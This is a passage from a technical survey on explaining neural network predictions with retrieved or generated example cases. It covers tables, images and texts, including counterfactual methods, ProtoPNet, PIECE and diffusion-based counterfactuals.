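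This may be because the 2005 method applies the query's weights to every stored row, while COLE computes separate contributions for each row. The differences also varied greatly by data set. On positions from the game Connect-4, agreement rose from 0.812 without weights to 1.000 with COLE, but on the Adult Census data it was already 0.987 without weights, and the best method added only 0.004. Before running these tests, Kenny and Keane removed the training rows that the network misclassified. This raised all the scores but, they report, hardly affected the ranking of the methods.

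### Cases nearer the decision boundary

A more distant row can be more convincing than the nearest one. In the loan example, B earned $20,000 more than the query and the bank still refused. If higher earners are less likely to be refused, B is better support for the refusal than an applicant on $35,000 would be, and arguably better than A. The argument is that the query certainly doesn't qualify if even B didn't, which lawyers call *a fortiori* reasoning.

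Doyle and colleagues built a retrieval method on this idea in 2004. An expert must draw a curve for every column and every class, so a table with 20 columns and two classes needs 40 curves. Each curve shows how useful a difference in either direction is for an explanation. If the prediction is that someone is over the drink-driving limit, a person who drank less and was still over it scores highly. In a test that Bridge and Cummins describe, an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest neighbour in eight out of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

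Bridge and Cummins avoid the curves by using the nearest row of a different class to locate the boundary. They tried three rules. In an example that considers only income, a refused applicant earns $40,000 and the nearest accepted applicant earns $62,000. Other refused applicants earn $50,000, $58,000 and $63,000.

- **Sim-Miss** selects the refused case closest to the accepted one. It picks $63,000, which lies beyond the accepted applicant and so isn't between the query and the boundary.
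- **Global-Sim** also requires the case to be closer to the query than the accepted one is. The applicant on $63,000 is $23,000 away, against $22,000 for the accepted one, so this rule picks $58,000.
- **Attr-Sim** applies that requirement column by column and prefers the case that meets it in the most columns.

The column requirement in Attr-Sim does not guarantee that a case lies between the query and the accepted case, though Bridge and Cummins treat the two conditions as equivalent. An applicant earning $30,000 meets the requirement but is $10,000 from the query in the wrong direction. Choosing the case closest to the accepted one will usually prevent this, but a program could simply check the direction.

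They tested the rules on breathalyser readings from 127 people in Dublin pubs. When a rule found no suitable case, the system used the nearest neighbour instead. This happened for 20% of queries with Sim-Miss, 41% with Global-Sim and 24% with Attr-Sim. Thirty staff and students then compared pairs of cases chosen by different methods. Although Sim-Miss has the crudest definition, it beat Doyle's method by 27 votes to 2 and tied with Attr-Sim at 14 each.

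Sixteen of the 30 had already heard of the idea, but the other 14 voted in much the same way. A bigger limitation is that the comparisons left out every query for which a system had used the nearest neighbour as a fallback. The votes therefore only rank ways of finding marginal cases. The evidence here that marginal cases are better than near ones is one expert's nine comparisons. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, agree that the nearest neighbour has shortcomings as an explanation, but note that a user may not see why a case chosen on other grounds is relevant.

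These systems classified people by their nearest neighbours. When the classifier is a network, the search for the boundary should use the network's predictions instead of the recorded labels. Otherwise the search can treat a misclassified training row as being across the boundary when it is on the same side as the query.

### Counterfactual rows

A marginal case supports the refusal, but the applicant may want to know what would have led to an acceptance, which a counterfactual shows. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in at most two columns. They base this limit on research into how people learn categories, and a later user study found that people preferred two or three differences.

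A comparison of rows of different classes in 20 well-known data sets found that, in nearly all of them, fewer than 1% of pairs met the standard for a good counterfactual. In a German credit data set with 914 rows and 20 columns, 99.9% of about 177,000 pairs differed in more than four columns. Exact matching exaggerates this scarcity because it counts incomes of $40,000 and $40,100 as different. In a data set on abalone, the share of pairs that met the standard rounded to 0% with exact matching, but with a small tolerance, just over 20% of the rows had at least one good counterfactual.

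Keane and Smyth's method reuses the few good pairs. For the refused renter aged 35 on $40,000, it works as follows:

1. Find all pairs of real rows that have different classes and differ in at most two columns, within the tolerance.
2. Select the pair whose refused member is most similar to the query. Suppose this is a 34-year-old renter on $42,000, paired with an accepted 34-year-old renter on $58,000.
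3. Keep the query's values in the columns where the pair matches, which are age and housing. Copy the accepted applicant's value in the column where the pair differs. The result is a 35-year-old renter on $58,000.
4. Ask the network to classify this new row. If it accepts, the row is the counterfactual.
5. If it refuses, go through the accepted applicants in order of their similarity to the query, and try each one's income until the network accepts. If none works, the method fails.

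On five data sets, about 11% of rows initially had a good counterfactual. Steps 1 to 4 raised this to just over 40%, and step 5 to just under 94%. The wine data set, with 6,400 rows, started at 6% and reached almost 90% using 559 pairs. The new rows from steps 1 to 4 were on average 1.2 times as far from their queries as the natural counterfactuals, and those from step 5 about 1.1 times. Choosing the closer of the two brought the ratio below 1 on every data set. Keane and Smyth used distance as a stand-in for usefulness and did not test the rows with people.

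The main alternative is to search for a counterfactual by optimisation, without using real rows. The formula of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, as Keane and Smyth give it, minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the candidate x′, y′ is the desired output, and λ sets the penalty for missing it. The distance d adds up the absolute differences in all columns, each divided by the column's median absolute deviation (MAD). For example, incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 200 thousand dollars have a median of 40. They differ from it by 20, 10, 0, 10 and 160, and the median of these differences is the MAD, 10. The MAD is much less sensitive to the one high earner than the range, which is 180. However, the MAD is 0 for any column in which more than half of the rows share a value, as many yes-or-no columns do, and the formula would then divide by zero.

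Mothilal, Sharma and Tan extended this approach in DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals that differ from one another. An applicant who was refused a loan might then see one row with a higher income and another with a smaller loan amount.

| | Plausibility | Number of columns changed | Columns that cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation (Wachter and colleagues) | Values can be ones that no real row has | Small total change, but tests found that more than four columns often change | Developer must lock them |
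| DiCE | Values can be ones that no real row has | One set of changes per counterfactual, so more for the user to compare | User can adjust how freely columns change |
| Keane and Smyth | Every value comes from a real row, but the combination may be new | At most two | Developer must leave out pairs that differ in them |

A row built from real values can still be implausible. If the chosen pair differed in years of employment, the method could give a 35-year-old another applicant's 25 years, which would mean starting work at ten. If the pair differed in gender, the method would advise the applicant to change theirs. Keane and Smyth's method makes implausible advice less likely, but it still needs a check on which columns depend on each other and which a person can change.

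Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, define a plausible counterfactual as one that is not an outlier among its neighbours and that connects to a region with many correctly classified rows. Their experiments suggest that such counterfactuals are harder to achieve. This makes sense, because the smallest change that gets an application accepted may put the applicant just over the decision boundary, in a region with few real applicants. To give reliable advice, a bank may therefore have to ask the applicant for a larger change.

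### Laying out a row

A viewer compares two rows column by column, so the layout determines much of what they notice. Nugent and Cunningham put the query and the case side by side and add a short text that lists the columns in order of their effect on the prediction and states which way each relevant difference shifts the result. In one example, the network predicted a blood alcohol level of 26 for a man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The case was a man who had a level of 21 after drinking 9.6 units over 270 minutes, and the text explained that the longer time and the smaller amount both lowered his level.

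Nugent and Cunningham credit McSherry with the observation that some values the two rows share are evidence against the prediction. For example, a steady job may have counted in favour of two applicants who were both refused for other reasons. Whether a shared value counts for or against the prediction matters because people may assume that all of them support it.

For the refused renter and case A, such a display could look like this:

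| | Query | Case A | Effect of the difference on the refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $41,000 | −0.01 |
| Housing | Renter | **Owner** | **−0.125** |
| Age | 35 | 36 | −0.0025 |
| Decision | Refused (predicted) | Refused | |

All three columns differ, so marking every difference would not show the viewer which ones matter. The table marks only the one with a sizeable effect on the prediction, following Nugent and Cunningham, who ignore differences that barely change it. This can look inconsistent to a user who sees several explanations. In one of their examples, a 9-kilogram gap in body weight went unmentioned, while in another, a 5-kilogram gap accounted for the whole difference.

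A full table with 30 or more columns is too much to take in, so Keane and Kenny suggest showing only the five most predictive. Leaving out columns can hide important differences, however. In the loan example, housing has a weight of 0.1, so a display of the single most important column would show incomes of $40,000 and $41,000 and hide the difference that matters most between the two people. A safer rule would add any column whose difference has a large effect, even if its weight is low. The choice is easier for counterfactuals, because Keane and Smyth's rows differ from the query in at most two columns and a display can mark both. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether viewers understand a changed category more easily than a changed number.

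### Networks that read training rows when they predict

All the methods described so far search for cases after the network has made its prediction. TabR, TabPFN and their successors are networks for tabular data that read training rows while computing the prediction. A separate retriever therefore seems unnecessary, since the network has already used the rows that could explain its prediction.

A common way for a network to read stored rows is attention. The network gives each row a score for its relevance to the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what it has computed from the rows. A developer can record the weights and show the rows with the highest ones. The simplest version averages the labels themselves. Suppose such a network predicts a house price of $300,000 from three sales:

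| | Attention weight | Price | Prediction without this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale 1 | 0.5 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Sale 2 | 0.3 | $250,000 | about $321,400 |
| Sale 3 | 0.2 | $375,000 | about $281,300 |

The last column assumes that the remaining weights grow in proportion to sum to 1. Sale 1 has the highest weight, but removing it doesn't change the prediction, because its price equals the average of the other two. It would still be a good case to show a buyer, because it is a similar house that sold for the predicted price. A developer who wants to know which row pushed the prediction up or down needs to see Sale 3 or Sale 2. Like similarity scores, attention weights can identify a good comparison but don't measure its influence on the prediction.

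Real networks usually average vectors instead of labels, and later layers process the result, so a row with a small weight can have a large effect. If the rows also exchange information in earlier layers, a high weight on one row may partly reflect the contents of another. Attention can also be spread over many rows. If ten rows have weights of 0.05 each and a thousand others have 0.0005 each, showing a viewer only the first ten leaves out half of the total weight.

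One test takes much less computation with these networks than with others. To find the effect of a row that the network reads at prediction time, a developer can delete it and run the network again without retraining. If deleting the rows with the highest attention weights changes predictions much more than deleting the same number of random rows, the weights identify rows that matter. Deleting one of two almost identical rows may change little because the other takes over its weight, so the developer should also delete such rows together.

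Deleting a row doesn't remove any effect it had on the network's learned weights during training, so a deletion test measures the row's full effect only if the network was trained on other data. Attention weights can suggest which rows to show, and a deletion test can check those suggestions, but a high attention weight alone doesn't establish that the prediction depended on the row.

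## Retrieving and showing images

A program can compare two table rows column by column because each column means the same thing in both. Pixel positions have no such fixed meaning, so the same position may show a bird's eye in one photograph and a leaf in another.

### Why pixel distance fails

Suppose a picture shows a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background, where white pixels have the value 1 and black pixels 0. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, so the squared distance between the two pictures is 40. An entirely black picture differs from the original in only 20 pixels, so by pixel distance it is more similar to the original than the picture with the shifted line is.

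Lighting causes a similar problem. A photograph of a handwritten digit at 28 by 28 pixels contains 784 values, each between 0 and 1. If a brighter lamp raises each value by 0.2, the squared distance between the old and new photographs is 784 × 0.04, or about 31. Drawing an eight-pixel bar across the top of an open 4, which turns it into a 9, adds at most 8. Backgrounds matter because they usually fill more of the frame than the object. If a bird takes up a fifth of a photograph, the nearest photograph by pixels will tend to have the same sky.

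*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) attributes such failures to the assumption that pixels are independent. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports how much metrics' agreement with human similarity judgments drops after a two-pixel shift in images 64 pixels wide. Agreement fell by over 7 percentage points on one test and about 18 on another for two metrics that are more refined than pixel distance but still compare images location by location. For metrics that use a network's features, it fell by almost nothing on the first test and by 1 to 7 points on the second.

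Pixel distance works when every image has the same layout, as in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits centred on a plain background. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels gets about 97% of these digits right.

For photographs, retrieval uses a network's representation. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a typical set-up. Near its end, the image network ResNet-50 represents a photograph as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, with 2,048 numbers in each. Averaging over the 49 cells leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image, which the retriever compares by cosine distance. The averaging makes the result less sensitive to shifts, because a feature such as a crest adds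 about the same amount to the average wherever it appears. A vote among the 20 nearest training images correctly classified 74.8% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, against 76.1% for the network's own output. Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, warn that distances between deep features have flaws too, and that researchers have examined them less thoroughly.

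### Two whole images, and a similarity the viewer has to guess

Averaging over the grid also discards where the two images match. Nguyen and colleagues show a photograph of an ibex against a blue sky with clouds, which the nearest-neighbour vote labelled a parachute because many parachute photographs have the same kind of sky. A viewer can work out that the sky was the reason, since an ibex and a parachute have little else in common. But two photographs of cardinals may share a crest, a pose, a branch and a blurred green background, and the viewer has to guess which of these produced the match.

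Retrieved images are easier to interpret when they show digits. Keane and Kenny describe a network that misread a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its twin system searched by contributions computed with DeepLIFT and retrieved training images labelled 0 that look very like cursive sixes. They conclude that the network's answer was reasonable given the examples it had learned from. Keane and colleagues show another 6, which a network misread as a 1, next to a similar training image of a 1.

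A developer can use these cases to check for labelling errors, because those zeros may have been mislabelled. The cases don't prove that the zeros caused the error, and showing that would require an estimate of their influence. The example is also unusually easy to interpret, because white strokes on black differ in little except shape.

### Activation maps over the query and the case

A feature activation map (FAM) can show the shared property by highlighting it in both pictures. It marks where each image activates the feature that contributed most to the prediction. In many image networks, COLE uses a feature's average activation over the grid. To draw the map, a program takes the top contributing feature's activation in each grid cell, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it as a heat map. It then maps the same feature in the retrieved case. If both maps highlight the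 bird's head, the viewer has some evidence that the head matters. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, the map for a correctly read 4 highlights the top of the digit, where a closing bar might have made it a 9.

A class activation map (CAM) covers all features instead of one:

M(r, s) = w₁A₁(r, s) + w₂A₂(r, s) + … + wₙAₙ(r, s)

Here Aᵢ(r, s) is the activation of feature i in row r and column s of the grid, and wᵢ is the feature's weight for the predicted class. The average of M over the grid equals the class score, apart from a constant, so the map divides the score by location. For the cardinal whose crest contributed 3 of the total 4.3, a FAM would show only the crest, while a CAM would also include the leaves and the tail.

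FAMs were introduced without being compared with other maps. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, later tested them against CAMs and other highlighting methods. They checked whether the score for the predicted class stayed high when they blanked out everything except the highlighted region, and how far it fell when they blanked out only that region. CAMs did best overall. On ImageNet, however, removing a small region changed the score little whichever method had chosen it, probably because these photographs contain many objects that the network can use. A highlighted region may therefore be enough to support the prediction without being necessary for it.

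A single heat map can also merge several reasons into one blob. Kenny and colleagues address this by linking individual regions of the query to regions of the cases:

1. Find the grid cell of the query with the highest value in the activation map.
2. Retrieve the 50 nearest training images.
3. In each of them, keep only the cells that matter to the network's prediction, meaning those above a set fraction of that image's highest value.
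4. Among the remaining cells, choose the one whose vector is closest to the query cell's vector, and draw a box around both.

Repeating this for the query's next most important cells gives several linked pairs. In one example, a network mistook a leopard for a cheetah, and three linked pairs suggest that it relied on spots and body parts that the two animals share.

For networks without a convolutional grid, such as vision transformers, a second version divides each image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and runs the network on each patch separately. When a network labelled a zebra "fence", this version linked the sky and grass around the zebra to training images of fences. It needs far more computation than the first version. With 50 neighbours, 30 patches in each and two runs per patch, one query takes about 3,000 runs of the network unless the developer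 stores the results in advance.

To test whether the regions in the training images matter, Kenny and colleagues blanked out candidate regions throughout the training data and trained the networks further. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell to 45.9% with superpixels blanked out, compared with 61.6% with random regions blanked out. On ImageNet the accuracies were closer, at 65.7% and 68.4%. This supports the claim that such regions contain what the network learns, at least for birds, but it doesn't show that the network learned a feature from the particular patch in a box.

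### Retrieval by matching regions

The methods above choose whole images first and add the boxes afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues instead use matching regions to choose the images. Their classifiers first find the 50 training images nearest to the query by the averaged representation. They then compare the query's 49 cells with those of each candidate and re-rank the candidates by their five best-matching pairs of cells. They predict the most common class among the top 20. The viewer sees five images with the five pairs marked in each. The researchers found that nine or more pairs made the pictures hard to read and three gave too little information.

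One version, EMD-Corr, pairs patches using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least total effort needed to turn one set of patches into the other. CHM-Corr uses a separate network trained to find corresponding points in two pictures. It matched the ibex to other ibexes mostly by comparing the animal rather than the sky, which corrected the label.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet with a misleading patch | CUB |
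|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 55.0 | 85.8 |
| Vote of nearest whole images | 74.8 | 59.3 | 85.5 |
| EMD-Corr | 74.9 | 59.4 | 85.0 |
| CHM-Corr | 74.4 | 59.9 | 83.3 |

The patch in the middle column is a small picture designed to make ResNet-50 classify images as "toaster". Matching regions helped against it, but by less than a point. Almost all of the gain over ResNet-50 came from voting among training images. A version restricted to five body parts from bird guides, such as the beak and tail, reached only 81.5% on CUB, so the parts experts name weren't the most useful ones for this classifier.

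The matches are a faithful account of these classifiers, but not necessarily of ResNet-50.

### Memory Wrap

Another way to make training images part of the prediction is to give them to the network's last layers. *Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) replaces the output layer of an existing image network with a small module that takes 100 random training images as input along with the query. The module uses attention to average the images' representations, weighting each by its cosine similarity to the query's representation, and passes the average to the final layers together with the query's representation.

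The sparsemax function converts the similarity scores into weights and sets small weights to exactly zero. For similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, sparsemax gives weights of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, whereas the more common softmax gives about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.19. An image with a weight of zero had no part in the prediction, so a developer can leave it out of the explanation. Among the remaining images, the highest-weighted one with the same predicted class as the input serves as a factual case, and the highest-weighted one with a different predicted class serves as a counterfactual case.

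The weighted images can show what the network relies on. La Rosa and colleagues shifted a photograph of a house number sideways so that a different digit was in the centre. The images with positive weights changed from fives and threes to mainly ones, which suggests that the network used the shape of the central digit. For another pair of photographs, the top images shared colours with the query but not shapes, which suggests that the network relied on the background.

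A counterfactual case at the top of the list is also a sign that the prediction may be wrong. With 5,000 training images of house numbers, one version of the network was right 88.7% of the time overall, but only 49.0% of the time when the highest-weighted image had a different predicted class from the query. This happened for about 5% of queries, so using it as a warning would flag roughly a quarter of the errors.

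Like attention weights over table rows, these weights don't measure influence. The 100 images are drawn at random, so the same query can return different cases on different runs.

### Prototypes decoded into pictures

Prototype networks compare the query with a fixed set of learned examples. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder restores it. For MNIST, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network learns 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from the encoded query to each prototype. The score for each digit is a weighted sum of these 15 distances. To show a prototype, the program passes its 40 numbers through the decoder.

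Nothing so far guarantees that a prototype will decode into a recognisable digit. Training therefore minimises four quantities together:

- the classification error
- the difference between each image and its restored version
- the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, which keeps prototypes realistic
- the distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data

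In an experiment with pictures of cars, leaving out the third quantity produced prototypes that did not look like real pictures, and leaving out the fourth produced several prototypes that looked alike. The complete network reached 99.22% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size.

The picture of a prototype doesn't show how the network uses it. One of the 15 looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for the digit 2, −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. A negative weight means that distance from the prototype lowers a digit's score, so being far from this "2" lowers a query's score for 7 more than its score for 2. A viewer who sees only the picture would misjudge its effect. The decoder also fails to produce realistic prototypes when the training data are natural photographs, according to *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018).

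### ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues' own network, ProtoPNet, does without a decoder by making every prototype a patch of a real training image. It processes a photograph of a bird as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. The network compares every cell with every prototype. There are ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, and each is a vector of the same length as a cell's.
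3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

The similarity between a cell's vector z and a prototype p is

log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give similarities of 9.2, 4.6, 2.4 and 0.7, so only very close matches score highly. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototypical head with a similarity of 6.5, and the wing matched a prototypical wing with 4.4.

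Training starts with weights of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. Two extra terms in the loss pull each image towards some prototype of its own species and push it away from those of other species. The next stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of the same species. A final stage adjusts the output weights and shrinks most of the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling out other species.

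Projection lets the display show real photographs, but it alters the network, so Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves some correct predictions unchanged. The proof requires the prototypes to move little and the top two species to have well-separated scores. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a gap of at least 13.9, more than that woodpecker's head and wing contributed together. Comparing accuracy is the more practical check. Depending on the underlying network, ProtoPNet was between 2.9 points more accurate and 3.5 points less accurate than the same network without prototypes.

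### Do the matched patches look alike?

ProtoPNet's explanation makes sense to a viewer only if patches that are close in the network's representation also look alike to people, and patches that look alike to people are also close in the representation. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) give counterexamples to both conditions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*.

The first experiment added noise to images of birds that the network had classified correctly. The noise was too faint for a person to see, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. It was designed to make a prototype less similar to the part of the image it had matched and more similar to another part. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before. The network still named the right species, so a user could not have noticed the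 problem from the label.

In the second experiment, they compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a developer collected data from several places. People can hardly see the difference. But when the researchers tested images of those species without this compression, their similarity to the prototype that had matched best dropped sharply. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, although the explanation highlighted parts of the bird.

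The JPEG experiment is more worrying than the noise experiment because mixed image sources are common, for example when hospitals pool scans from different machines. Few users of a bird classifier will face an attack with deliberate noise, and such noise fools most image networks. A layperson can see that a bird's head is not a stomach, but could easily miss a similar mistake in a medical scan.

ProtoPNet's boxes may also leave out some of the pixels that produced a match. ProtoPNet draws a box by enlarging the grid of similarities, in which each cell lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The box therefore shows where the matching vector sits in the grid, but in a deep network such as ResNet-34, that vector can depend on pixels from the whole photograph. A developer can test whether a match depended on the surroundings by blanking out everything outside the box and checking whether the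 similarity drops sharply.

Researchers have proposed fixes for each of these problems. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on perturbed images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), Nauta and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add measurements of how hue and shape affect a match to the display. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes two methods that change the prototypes themselves. Gen-ProtoPNet lets a prototype cover several cells, and XProtoNet lets its size and position vary, which suits parts that don't fit a small square. The same paper proposes DProtoNet, which brings back a decoder to draw the prototypes. This again raises the question of whether the drawing matches what the network computes.

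None of these changes limits which pixels a cell depends on. A network can limit them if its layers combine information only within a small neighbourhood, as Brendel and Bethge showed in 2019 with a classifier that scores small patches separately. A box around a match would then contain every pixel the match depends on, but the network could no longer use the relation between distant parts, such as the length of a tail compared with the body. People might still not see the similarity, because the match could depend on JPEG traces inside the box. Finding out whether they see it requires asking them, as the HIVE study did.

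### Why image counterfactuals are usually generated

Tabular datasets sometimes, though rarely, contain a real counterfactual row that differs from the query in only one or two columns. But photographs of two birds of different species nearly always differ in pose, lighting and background too. The nearest training image with a different prediction therefore shows what the other class looks like, but not which difference changed the prediction.

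A program can instead change the pixels of the query until the prediction changes. If it searches for the smallest such change, it usually finds an adversarial example, a picture with changes too small for people to see. Kenny and Keane show an 8 that their network misclassified as a 3. The smallest edit changed the prediction to 8, but the picture looked the same. To get visible and plausible changes, researchers add a generator, a network trained to produce images like those in the training data.

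### PIECE

Kenny and Keane's method, PIECE, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. PIECE first searches for the z that reproduces the query as closely as possible. If the classifier being explained mislabeled the query, the counterfactual class is the true label. If it labeled the query correctly, PIECE changes z step by step to weaken the prediction and uses the first different class that the classifier predicts.

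To find exceptional features, PIECE measures how unusual the value of each feature in the last layer before the output would be in the counterfactual class. Suppose a feature responds to a closed upper loop and is active in 98% of the training images that the network classifies as 8, with an average activation of 2. In the misread query, its value is 0. The feature is inactive in only 2% of those images, below the 5% threshold, so the value is exceptional. For active features, PIECE fits a probability curve to the activations in the class and applies the same threshold to unusually low or high values.

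PIECE then replaces the exceptional features with their expected values, starting with the least probable feature, so the loop feature rises from 0 to about 2. It changes only features that count against the counterfactual class. For a semi-factual, it stops just before the change that would alter the prediction. In one example, a 9 has its loop opened so far that it resembles a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9.

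The changed features are a list of numbers, which PIECE has to turn into an image to show the user. It searches for a new z whose generated image, when the network processes it, has features as close as possible to that list.

The last step searches for a close match, so the picture may not have exactly the intended features. A developer should run the network on it to confirm the prediction. PIECE also replaces all the exceptional features that count against the class, even if fewer would have changed the prediction. The result is a clear 8 instead of a borderline one, so it can overstate how much had to change.

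On 163 MNIST digits, PIECE's counterfactuals were much closer to real training images in the network's representation than those of four other methods, with an average distance of 0.41 against 0.99 or more. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained only on PIECE's images reached 69% of the accuracy it gets when trained on real ones, compared with 44% for the next-best method. On CIFAR-10 the advantage in distance was smaller, at 1.17 against 1.48. For semi-factuals, Kenny and Keane scored an image higher the more its pixels differed from the query. PIECE also scored best on this measure, but a digit that had only been moved sideways would score well too, even though the shift explains nothing. More heavily changed semi-factuals were also less plausible. The tests involved no people, and small digits are about the easiest images to generate.

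### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for generating photographs. They learn to remove noise from images, and a counterfactual method can steer them while they do it:

1. Add noise to the query until the details disappear but the layout remains.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps.
3. At each step, adjust the image slightly in the direction that raises the network's probability for the counterfactual class, and apply a second adjustment that keeps it close to the query.
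4. Run the network on the finished image to check the prediction.

The network being explained has usually learned from clean images, so its response to a noisy one is unreliable. A program can avoid this problem by having the diffusion model estimate the clean image at each step and computing the adjustment from that estimate. Removing noise also tends to erase faint adversarial patterns, because they don't resemble anything in the diffusion model's training data.

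The amount of noise determines how much the model can change the image. With too little, it can recolour a bird's wing but not reshape its beak. If there is too much, it may produce a different bird on a different branch, and the viewer then has to compare two pictures that differ in many ways. A mask that allows changes in only one region keeps the background fixed, but someone has to choose that region in advance, which restricts where the explanation can lie.

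### What is lost when the case never existed

If a network classifies a mole as malignant and shows a similar mole from its training data, a doctor can look up that mole's biopsy result. A generated image of a mole has no biopsy result, only the label the network gives it, so it isn't independent evidence that the prediction is right. It also can't expose an error in the training data, as the zeros that looked like sixes might have done.

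A generated picture also depends on both the generator and the network being explained. Suppose that most malignant moles in the generator's training data appear next to a ruler. When the generator produces a malignant version of a harmless mole, it may darken the mole and add a ruler. The viewer can't tell whether the network responded to the colour, the ruler or both.

Developers can measure some of these effects. They can have the generator reproduce the query without changing its class, so that any differences come from the generator alone. They can also reverse one change at a time, such as removing the ruler, and run the network again to see which changes affected the prediction.

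A generated case shows the same mole in the same light with only a few differences, a comparison that a collection of photographs rarely contains. Hospitals may also prefer generated cases because they need not show a patient's image. An earlier version of PIECE changed the exceptional features in the same way, but then retrieved the training image closest to the changed list of features instead of generating one. This gives the viewer a real image with a real label, but that image also differs from the one being explained in ways that have nothing to do with the prediction.

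## Retrieving and showing texts

Comparing texts by the words they share fails for much the same reason as comparing images pixel by pixel. The reviews "good, not boring" and "boring, not good" use the same three words to express opposite opinions, and two reviews can agree completely without having a word in common.

### Documents, sentences and spans

A case can be a whole document, a sentence or a span of consecutive words. Someone can look over five photographs in seconds, but reading five 240-word film reviews takes five minutes at 240 words a minute. Shorter cases save time but lose context. For example, "That alone makes it worth watching" means little without the sentence before it.

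Short cases can also be mislabelled, because film review datasets usually have one label per review. If a program cuts "The plot is thin" out of a favourable review and displays it with the review's label, the viewer sees a complaint marked "positive". A developer can instead show the network's prediction for the sentence alone, but that label is not evidence independent of the network.

The network may not have processed all of a long document. BERT, a language network released by Google in 2018 that many text classifiers build on, accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers often cut off the rest of the text. Most of a retrieved 2,000-word article may then have had no effect on the network, so a display should mark where the network's input ended.

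### Shared words and shared patterns

The reviews in this table and the representations used for the last column are invented. A sentiment network classifies the query review as positive or negative.

| | Text | Label | Word overlap with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The plot of Harbour Lights is thin, but Vera Lund's performance saves it. | Positive (predicted) | – | – |
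| Case A | The plot of Harbour Lights is thin, and Vera Lund's performance sinks it. | Negative | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Case B | The plot of Harbour Lights is clever, and Vera Lund's performance is superb. | Positive | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Case C | These songs are forgettable, yet a wonderful cast rescues this musical. | Positive | 0 | 1.00 |

Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The query and A share 11 of 15 words. The last column is based on a network with three features, which respond to complaints, to praise and to praise that outweighs a complaint. Their activations are (1, 1, 1) for the query, (2, 0, 0) for A, (0, 2, 0) for B and (0.9, 1, 1) for C.

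Ranking by word overlap puts A first, but A is a negative review of the film discussed in the query. Requiring the same label as the query selects B instead, which is about the same film but mentions no faults. Ranking by the network's representation selects C, which is about a different film but has the same "weak, but saved by" pattern as the query.

BM25, a common refinement of word overlap, gives rare words more weight than common ones and adjusts for text length. Here it would favour the reviews of the same film even more, because the title and the actor's name are the rarest words in the query.

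A real sentiment network may have no feature for the pattern. It only has to separate positive reviews from negative ones, so its last layers may give nearly the same representation to every clearly positive review. B and thousands of other reviews would then be as close to the query as C. An earlier layer may preserve more of the pattern, so developers need to compare layers for texts as Dong and colleagues did for photographs.

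### Which model the neighbours explain

The most direct way to explain a classifier is to search its representations. BERT puts a marker at the start of each text, and classifiers built on it usually compute their prediction from the vector for that marker. A program can store this vector for every training text and find the ones nearest to the vector of the text being classified.

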